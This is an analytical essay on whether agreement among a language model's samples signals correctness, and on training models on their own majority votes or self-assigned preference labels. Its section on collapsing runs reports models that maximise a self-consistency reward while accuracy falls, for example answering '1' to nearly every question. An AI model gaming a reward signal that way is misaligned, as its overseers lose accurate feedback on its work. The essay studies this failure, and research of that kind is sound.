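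There is good evidence that a model's answer is more likely to be correct when its samples agree. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of semantic entropy, which needs no training on labeled examples, stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three families of models. They also trained a classifier on labeled examples to predict errors from the model's internal state, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.691 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.892 for Qwen 2.5 3B on trivia questions.

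So agreement is evidence of truth on questions like these. How strong it is depends on how often the model's samples agree when it is right and how often they agree when it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a model's most common answer is right on half the questions in a benchmark. Its samples agree strongly on 80% of the questions it gets right and on 10% of those it gets wrong. An answer with strong agreement then has an 89% chance of being right. Now suppose the model is also right half the time on a new task, and its samples still agree strongly on 80% of the questions it gets right, but also on 60% of those it gets wrong. The chance that an answer with strong agreement is right falls to 57%.

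The developer cannot tell from the samples that this has happened. The samples would agree strongly on 70% of the questions, up from 45% on the benchmark, but the increase would be the same if errors still scattered as before and the model's accuracy had risen to 86%. The developer needs questions with known answers to distinguish the two cases.

Researchers compared samples with answer keys on past benchmarks and established that correct answers cluster. The reply therefore depends on an added premise, that the same pattern holds for the task at hand. Evidence for this premise has to come from outside the model's samples, so the reply does not refute the argument.

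Agreement among samples doesn't always indicate truth. In *HalluScan* (2026), a test of detection methods on 600 responses, semantic entropy, which measures how much samples differ in meaning, was higher for correct responses than for made-up ones, because the small models in the test varied their correct answers more. The researchers reversed the score's direction before reporting its performance, which a developer without labels wouldn't have known to do.

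Benchmarks also have a selection problem, because they contain only questions that somebody could answer. Developers most need a substitute for the answer key on questions that are too new or too difficult for anyone to answer, and those are the questions on which they know least about how a model's errors behave. Farquhar and colleagues hope to detect errors even on questions "to which humans might not know the answer", but the questions in their tests all had reference answers or human labels.

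### A gauge checked against itself

A developer without labels might try to test the majority answer to each question by drawing ten new samples. If the new majority almost always matches the old one, they might conclude that the majority is reliable.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described this mistake in 2000 with the case of Roxanne, a driver who has never checked whether her gas gauge works. When she sees that the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and from these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. The gauge in his story happens to be reliable, so under this theory Roxanne seems to have knowledge at every step, although she has never looked in the tank.

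A developer who grades the majority answer against itself makes exactly Roxanne's mistake, because the comparison would come out the same even if the answer were wrong. The method is faulty even though the majority may well be right on most questions, just as the gauge was.

The comparison fits less well for agreement among separate samples, because samples can disagree, whereas a single reading always matches itself. Drawing ten samples is more like tapping the gauge ten times to see whether the needle moves. Tapping can reveal a loose needle, which corresponds to a confabulation. But a needle stuck at "full" will stay there however often Roxanne taps, and she would need a dipstick or a fuel pump to check the fuel level.

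### More samples and a sharper model

In the textbook case, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, and its other samples are scattered among different wrong answers. If one wrong answer instead has probability 0.5 and the others share the remaining 0.2, the model is just as accurate on a single sample, but that wrong answer now wins the vote.

With ten samples, the leading wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 71% of the time, and the right one gets more about 18% of the time. With a hundred samples, the wrong answer is ahead about 99% of the time. With a thousand, the right answer has less than a one in a billion chance of catching up. A single sample would be right 30% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy on this question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that the accuracy of voting "improves monotonically" with the number of samples. That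 can be true on average over a benchmark where the model's most likely answer is usually right, but it is false for every question where the most likely answer is wrong.

The amount of agreement doesn't help us tell whether the leading answer is correct here. That answer has 50% of the samples in this example, compared with 30% in the textbook case, where the vote was right.

The model itself can also change. Suppose training sharpens its distribution, so that likely answers become likelier at the expense of the rest. A simple way to represent this is to raise each probability to a power $\beta$ and rescale:

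$$p_\beta(a) = \frac{p(a)^\beta}{\sum_b p(b)^\beta}.$$

If two other wrong answers split the remaining 0.2 equally, sharpening has the following effect:

| $\beta$ | Agreement (share of the leading answer) | Accuracy (share of the right answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Agreement among the model's samples rises from 0.5 to 1 while accuracy falls from 0.3 to 0. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the model was steadily improving. Rewarding the model for matching its own vote would cause the decline in accuracy.

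Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Mistral 7B's confident errors rose from 97 to 1,366 and its confident correct answers from 2,378 to 4,133, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%. Overall accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6%. The two versions received different prompts, which accounts for some of the difference. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three models with identical prompts, the trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

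### How often wrong answers agree

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often a model's samples all agree on an error. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. When a model hallucinated, meaning it gave a false or unsupported answer, all its samples fell into one group in 39% of cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, and in 99% of cases on Financial Summaries, which asks for summaries of invented financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in all these cases, as it is for a correct answer that the model repeats every time.

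The higher figure probably overstates how often the model repeated the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, rather than by whether the answers imply each other. Two long summaries that differ in one figure can therefore easily land in the same group. A variant of the method that keeps the degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups reached an AUROC of 0.750 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy, so those samples must have differed in some informative way. But on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, the variant scored only 0.468. The labels also have a weakness, since another model, GPT-4.1, decided which answers were hallucinations.

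Disagreement among samples can also mislead. One question in AmbigQA is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that varies its answer here may be right every time.

Token probabilities often reveal errors that agreement between samples misses. If a model gives the wrong year a probability of 95% and the right one 5%, it will write the wrong year in all ten samples about 60% of the time, but its probabilities will still show the 5%. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score adds the average entropy over the most likely candidates for each token to a measure of how much the model's confidence varies between samples. On finance and law questions, TopK had an AUROC of 0.747 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.508 for standard semantic entropy.

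TopK also helped when all the samples fell into one group. In six of the seven datasets, its median score was higher for hallucinations than for other answers. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for answers without hallucinations. A classifier that combined both kinds of signal did best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it had to train on labeled answers from the same dataset.

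Some useful signals take much less computation. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The model's confidence in the first token of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten extra samples. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, comparing the words in the samples scored 0.836 on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.691 for semantic entropy, although with 200 questions the confidence intervals overlap. These signals are often better evidence than agreement, but they are also computed from the model's own distribution, so the first premise still applies.

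Agreement is least useful on the answers a model gives most confidently. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled new answers to the same questions. Mistral repeated its wrong answer 68.4% of the time and Qwen 72.3%, while the right answer appeared in about 7% and 6% of the new samples. In a test on Llama 3 8B, voting over ten samples removed only 22 of 324 confident errors.

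They also report that agreement among samples barely distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. The entropy of the model's final output probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Still, discarding the fifth of confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. Classifiers using Mistral's internal activations reached an AUROC of about 0.80, but they were trained on thousands of answers already labeled as right or wrong.

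The two near-chance figures need some caution. Selecting only confident answers removes most of the questions on which samples disagree, so agreement varies little among the questions that remain. In another analysis, Huang and colleagues kept only errors that recurred across at least five samples, and if they reused those errors here, that selection would itself produce a poor result. Their numbers are also inconsistent. For Qwen, they list a false-alarm rate of zero when agreement catches 95% of the errors, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95.

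They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 on raw models to 0.51 on models trained as assistants. That cannot be true of such models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues got 0.790 with models trained to follow instructions. The repetition rates are more convincing and are enough to show that many confident errors recur when the model is sampled again.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

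In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. If a model invents a university for someone in a biography, it may then invent a matching degree and thesis. The later claims fit the text so far, so the model may assign them high probability.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy, or how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Another model with web search checked each claim. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common, at 10,900 compared with 2,858.

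Chakrabarti explains this by comparing the model's probability for each possible next token, $p_M$, with that of a stronger model, $p_O$. Write $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$ for their disagreement about a token. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta).$$

The first part is the square of the average disagreement. That average equals the tokens' average surprisal under the stronger model minus the weaker model's entropy. The second part is how much the disagreement varies from token to token, and computing it requires the stronger model's probabilities. This is the same two-premise argument as before, with a stronger model in place of the truth.

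The model's entropy can still correlate with the second part, and both rise at the first false claim. The entropy then halves within one token, while the disagreement takes three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based only on the model's own distribution miss part of the error.

The semantic entropy results only partly support this, because they compare false claims with other false claims. If entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, a detector with a lower threshold could separate true claims from false ones as well as before. An AUROC for the follow-on claims would settle this, but Chakrabarti leaves that comparison open and does not claim to outperform existing detectors.

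Adding the stronger model gave a usable signal. Sorting tokens by how the two models disagreed separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. But the stronger model was usually a larger member of the same family, so it may have learned some of the same mistakes.

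## Training a model on the majority of its own answers

Models rewarded for matching their own majority vote often improve, sometimes nearly as much as models trained with an answer key. They improve even though this reward should make them worse on every question where their most common answer is wrong. But in some runs, the model ends up giving the same answer to almost every question.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

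Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had models train on the questions of a benchmark without seeing the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. They call this test-time reinforcement learning, after the general name for training with rewards. Each round of their method has five steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most frequent one as the label.
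3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. To save computation, only 32 of the responses go on to the next step.
4. The program converts each reward into a group-relative advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the others to the same question.
5. The training procedure makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It adds up these changes over a batch of questions and applies them to the model's parameters in one update.

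The model then samples again, so the labels change as the model does. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes essentially the same loop.

Write $r_i$ for the reward of response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ for the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

In the ten-sample example, with seven As, three Bs and an answer key that lists B, the majority label gives each A an advantage of 0.65 and each B an advantage of −1.53. The answer key would give the same values with opposite signs, so majority training pushes the model in the opposite direction on this question. If all ten samples agreed, every advantage would be zero and the question would have no effect on the update.

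The method worked well on most of the benchmarks Zuo and colleagues tried. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier ones. The latter score was close to what the same model achieved after training on the test's real answers. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

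Part of the improvement on MATH-500 could come from the model learning always to give its majority answer, which would raise its accuracy from 46.7% to 66.4%, the share of questions on which the majority of 64 samples was right before training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that rewarding the majority answer to a question drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. If training on each question affected only that question, the majority answers would stay the same and would still be right on 66.4% of the questions. After training, they were right on 85.2%.

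Zuo and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37% of the questions at first, but 92% of the rewards were right. A wrong label still correctly gives a reward of 0 to any wrong answer that differs from it, and the model's wrong answers varied widely.

The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The model initially got about 13% of its answers right, so a rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time, yet the model would learn nothing from it. When the label is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is wrong. Scattered errors limit the damage from a wrong label, but they don't explain how the model came to give right answers to questions where its majority answer had been wrong.

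### Runs that collapse

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems. They used the majority-vote reward plus up to one point for presenting the answer in the required format. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model was answering "1" to nearly every question. The remaining accuracy came from the roughly 2.4% of questions whose correct answer is "1".

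The model may still have been able to do the mathematics. In one problem, it correctly calculated the sum of the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes as −5/3, but gave 1 as its final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same behavior in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. That model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, but answered "0" and got the full reward because all its other samples also answered "0".

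Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose to nearly 100%, but the majority labels were almost all wrong throughout, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. On a set of 1,351 mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, test-time reinforcement learning lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

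Larger models can also deteriorate. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with majority rewards, and its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% before falling to 75.1%. Yang and colleagues also note that majority-vote training can help at first and then collapse. Published results therefore depend on when the researchers stop the run. Ye and colleagues used a validation set with known answers to pick the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for the methods that collapsed. Wang and colleagues always report the last checkpoint, because a developer without labels wouldn't know when the decline began. The developer couldn't detect it from the reward, which was almost perfect when Ye and colleagues' model was at its worst.

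Ye and colleagues also explain how a single answer can take over. They treat the model's final answer as a choice among options, each with a score. Part of each option's score is the same for every question. When "1" wins a vote, the update raises its score, including the shared part, so "1" becomes slightly more likely on all the other questions and wins more votes there. Once every sample is "1", all the advantages are zero and the model stops changing.

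Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it does little to prevent collapse. The penalty adds up over all the tokens in a response, and the final answer takes up only a few of them, so the model incurs a much smaller penalty if it reaches agreement by changing its answers than by changing its reasoning. The analysis shows that a collapsed model tends to stay collapsed and that small deviations die out, but not how likely a given run is to collapse.

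### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that majority training should be understood by looking at the whole batch rather than one question at a time. Each question in a batch has a gradient, the direction in which its rewards push the parameters, and the update is the sum of these gradients. Since all questions share the same parameters, the model's output on each question changes mostly because of the other questions in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

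Training a model on its majority answers can improve it even on questions where the majority is wrong. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them, because training on the other questions improved the model's mathematics in general.

This works only if the wrong labels don't all push in the same direction themselves. Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the gold update, the one the answer key would have produced from the same responses. They split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

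$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that majority training fails to deliver. As long as $\beta$ is below 1, shrinkage only makes the step smaller. The second part changes the direction of the step, and its length relative to the gold update, $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$, is the misdirection. They derive

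$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction with a wrong majority label. The errors have typical size $s_e$, and the gold gradients have typical size $s_g$. The coherences $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far the errors and the gold gradients, respectively, point the same way across questions. Coherence is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

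Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, that errors and gold gradients are equally large, and that the gold gradients have a coherence of 0.02. The formula then gives these misdirections:

| Coherence of the errors | Batch of 256 | Batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.045 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

For incoherent errors and a batch of 256, $R_\perp^2 = 0.3/(1 + 255 \times 0.02) = 0.049$, so $R_\perp = 0.22$. Incoherent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size. The gold gradients share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the batch size once the batch is well above $1/\rho_g$, which is 50 questions here. In a large enough batch, the summed errors are therefore small compared with the summed gold gradients.

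With a coherence of 0.045, the errors grow as fast as the gold signal, so the misdirection never falls below $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g} = 0.45$. Without shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.45 turns the update about 24° away from the gold direction.

Whether the errors are coherent can matter more than how many labels are wrong. With a batch of 10,000 and the same assumptions, coherent errors on 5% of the questions produce a misdirection of 0.08, while incoherent errors on 60% produce 0.05.

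### Measuring the direction of the errors

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradients of five models before any majority training, scoring the same responses once with the majority vote and once with the answer key. Updates from different questions never point in quite the same direction, even if both use the key, so they split the questions into halves and measured the cosine of the angle between the answer-key updates from each half. The cosine is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. They then replaced one of the answer-key updates with a majority-vote update.

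| Model | Gold against gold | Majority against gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

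The last column estimates the cosine between the two updates in an unlimited batch. It corrects for the noise from a limited number of questions and can exceed 1 by chance. All five intervals include 1, so the test found no systematic difference in direction. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models, since a cosine of 0.921 would mean an angle of about 23°.

The majority-vote errors also had almost no shared direction. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, the gold gradients for Qwen3-4B-Base had an average cosine of 0.0066 with one another. The average for the majority-vote errors was 0.0002, no higher than for rewards that Wilson and colleagues drew at random.

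They then corrupted the answer key's rewards in an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped about the same fraction, but chose the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors consistently favored shorter responses.

| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
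|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly flipping labels left the direction intact at every rate, although the 30% figure was too noisy for a confidence interval. Flipping 30% of labels by length made the update point slightly away from the gold direction. This is strong evidence for the central claim, because the two versions have nearly the same number of errors but in different patterns.

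### Why the answer key still wins

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with each reward. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), compared with the 7.3% expected from drawing fresh samples alone. Something the model learned on other questions must have helped, which explains how the majority score on MATH-500 can rise.

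Some of what carries over may have little to do with mathematical insight. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems before training, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. It gained only 16.8 points on the hardest problems. A mathematics model that fails three-quarters of the easiest problems probably has trouble finishing and stating its answer, and learning to do this more reliably would help on every question. Wilson and colleagues warn that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

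Rewards from the answer key still worked better than rewards from the majority answer. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of majority training raised the accuracy of a single sample by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for gold training. The accuracy of the majority of 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority training and to 84.5% with gold training. Majority training therefore achieved about 90% of gold training's gain on single samples, but only about a quarter of its gain on the majority vote. It mostly taught the model to give on the first try answers it could already find by voting.

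Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so misdirection within each step can't fully explain it. Errors may also build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between errors from different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the gold updates and 0.001 for random rewards. This small shared component made the errors accumulate slightly faster than chance would predict.

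### Does the account explain the collapses?

Wilson and colleagues expect majority training to fail when a model revisits the same questions until their errors accumulate, or when many questions share a misconception. Wang and colleagues' run on AIME 2025 looks like the first case. It used only 30 questions, 24 per batch, and went through them 240 times. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared gold signal overtakes the noise at 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model, so these batches were too small to average out even incoherent errors. The run also repeated the same questions on every pass, so there were no new questions to cancel their errors.

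But repetition alone doesn't cause a collapse. Wang and colleagues also used test-time reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for 240 passes on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same problems that produced Zuo and colleagues' best-known result. Its accuracy rose from 11.1% to 19.1%. The model that collapsed started with almost no correct labels to offset the wrong ones, so the fraction of wrong labels does matter when it gets close to 100%.

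The gradient test largely leaves out this situation. If all of a model's responses to a question are wrong, the answer key gives them the same reward, so the gold gradient is zero. Wilson and colleagues excluded questions whose responses were all wrong or all right, which removed 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the all-wrong questions, the majority vote can still reward a wrong answer. When they put the excluded questions back, the misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The majority-vote update also became larger, so the angle between the two updates grew less, from about 22° to about 28°. The corrected cosine was still 0.985, which suggests that these errors would also average out over enough questions, but 30 very hard problems are too few for a weak model.

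The collapse Ye and colleagues reported is harder to explain. Their model trained on 7,500 problems in batches of 128, so neither the training set nor the batches were small. By the end, its errors clearly shared a direction, since nearly every wrong label was "1". But Wilson and colleagues ran their gradient test on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found its errors incoherent at the start of training. So a clean result on that test evidently doesn't guarantee a stable run.

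The feedback loop that Ye and colleagues describe could connect the two findings. A slight preference for one answer would be too small to detect at first, but each round of voting would strengthen it. The small shared component in Wilson and colleagues' nine steps is consistent with this explanation, but it is weak evidence. Their training runs lasted only 26 steps, while Ye and colleagues' lasted hundreds and used a learning rate three times as high. Neither study measured the coherence of the errors as a collapse began, which would be the obvious way to test the connection.

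The prediction about misconceptions is plausible, but these experiments are nearly all on mathematics and don't test it. Suppose a model has learned an out-of-date tax rate and uses it to answer 500 different tax questions. Its majority answers are wrong on all 500 for the same reason, and rewarding them reinforces the old rate each time. Another 500 tax questions would only add more errors of the same kind. Unrelated false beliefs might do less harm to the rest of the model, though training could still entrench each of them.

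A developer can't tell from the votes which situation they are in. The coherence of the errors depends on the difference between the majority-vote gradients and the gold gradients, and computing the gold gradients requires an answer key. Wilson and colleagues' result gives a condition under which majority labels are safe to train on, but checking that condition for a new kind of question requires outside labels.

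### Repairs without outside evidence

One way to make majority training safer is to ignore votes that are too close. The usual method instead gives each winning response more weight when the vote is weaker. If a fraction $f$ of the responses match the label, each of them gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 0.65 when 70% of the responses agree and 2 when only 20% do.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, accept a majority label only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and is more than 12.5 percentage points ahead of the next. Otherwise they reward no answer as correct. They also penalize answers with less than 12.5% of the votes, but only if the model was more uncertain than average while writing them. Rare answers are usually wrong, and the uncertainty condition protects some of those that are right.

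With 32 samples per question, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary majority training. Most of the difference comes from Minerva, a set of science problems. Ordinary majority training peaked at 14.5% there and then got worse, while the new method reached 41.6%. On the other four benchmarks, the new method's average advantage is about 2.8 points. Preventing a collapse is still very useful, especially when the developer has no way to detect one.

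The penalties seem to matter at least as much as the abstentions. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% with the full method, 3.9% when Yan and colleagues removed the voting thresholds, and 1.2% when they removed the penalties. These differences amount to one or two problems out of 30, so they are only suggestive.

Abstaining doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. In the ten-sample example, A has 70% of the votes and a lead of 40 points, so it passes both thresholds and the model trains on the wrong answer. The rule can also discard good labels, such as a right answer that wins with only 30% of the votes because the wrong ones are scattered. This may have happened to Qwen2.5-3B on Minerva, where the method scored 29.5% and ordinary majority training scored 31.6%. Yan and colleagues think the small model's votes were too scattered, partly because equivalent answers were counted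 as different, and that the rule therefore left it with too few positive labels.

Ye and colleagues instead block the shortcut through the final answer. They still compute rewards from the votes, but the update ignores the tokens inside the answer box, so it can change only the reasoning and the formatting. To earn more reward, the model has to reason in a way that leads to the popular answer. They also replace the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the votes, and they collect more votes by showing the model pairs of its own solutions and asking for a short final answer.

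On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the full method averaged 35.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for the best checkpoint of majority training and 35.6% for training with an answer key. When the mask was removed, training collapsed again. Ye and colleagues also tried weakening the update on the answer tokens instead of removing it. Training stayed stable at a quarter of the normal strength, but accuracy declined slowly at half strength and collapsed quickly at three-quarters. These results are good evidence that the answer tokens drive this kind of collapse.

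But masking doesn't correct the labels. In the ten-sample example, the model would still get more reward for the reasoning that leads to A. Still, of the 3,795 questions that the model initially got wrong in all eight samples, Ye and colleagues report that it had solved about 65% at least once by the end of training. That count is cumulative, so some of the gain comes from many more attempts, and a question counts as solved even if the model later goes back to a wrong answer.

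A third approach, described in *Co-rewarding* (2025), rephrases each question and uses the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. This often removes the reward for mistakes that depend on the wording, but not for mistakes the model makes under both wordings. In the paper's tests on three Qwen models, the accuracy of the majority votes stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority training. The method was less reliable in Wang and colleagues' tests, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 10.8% on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, about as low as with ordinary majority training.

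Wang and colleagues' own method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is split. It also saves the responses to any question on which all the samples agree, and trains on them again if the majority later changes. The method raised the model's score on the same MMLU-Pro questions from 39.5% before training to 45.3%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, using the saved responses raised the final score from 56.3% to 58.4%. But if a unanimous answer is wrong, saving it makes the error harder to undo. The method also did not stop the 1.5-billion-parameter model from collapsing on AIME 2025.

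Wang and colleagues designed their method only for errors that come from drawing too few samples. They write that when the model's most likely answer is wrong, a developer generally cannot identify or correct the error without external supervision. Fixing such errors requires outside information, which a developer can get by running code to check the most common answer, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes, or by buying labels for selected questions, for example.

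## Preference and truth labels that the model writes for itself

A majority vote doesn't work for advice or summaries, because two good responses almost never match. For these tasks, developers can have the model judge which of two responses is better, or whether a statement is true, and use its verdict as the label.

### Written principles and self-assigned scores

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to avoid harmful responses without any human labels for which responses are harmful. They started from a model that human feedback had trained to be helpful but not harmless. The first stage of their method has four steps:

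1. The model responds to a prompt that someone wrote to provoke harmful behavior, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbor's wifi.
2. It criticizes its response in light of a written principle, chosen at random from a short list.
3. It rewrites the response to address the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat with other principles.
4. A pretrained model trains on the final versions.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human rankings of harmlessness in the data for the preference model, which scores the chatbot's responses during training.

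People supplied about ten principles, a few worked examples, the harmful prompts and all the helpfulness labels, which were used to train both the starting model and the preference model. They supplied no harmlessness labels. The principles determine the question the model has to answer, but if the model misreads a principle, there is no human harmlessness label to contradict it.

Human crowdworkers evaluated the finished chatbot and preferred it to earlier chatbots trained on human harmlessness labels. This is good evidence that the model's own labels were sound on harms that crowdworkers can recognize, but it is not good evidence about harms they would miss.

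Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B score its own responses to ordinary requests. The model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers then trained it on 3,964 pairs of its best- and worst-scoring responses with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. The improved model wrote and scored the responses for the next round's 6,942 pairs.

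The method relied on more outside input than its name suggests. The model first trained on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to judge responses. It wrote those judgments itself, but the researchers kept them only if its scores ranked the responses in the same order as human raters had. The researchers added no human labels after this first stage, but they wrote the scoring rubric, a separate fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round of training.

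The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over three versions. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that such methods do poorly in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The rubric may have contributed to the lack of improvement, since it awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness.

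### The clean answer as a target

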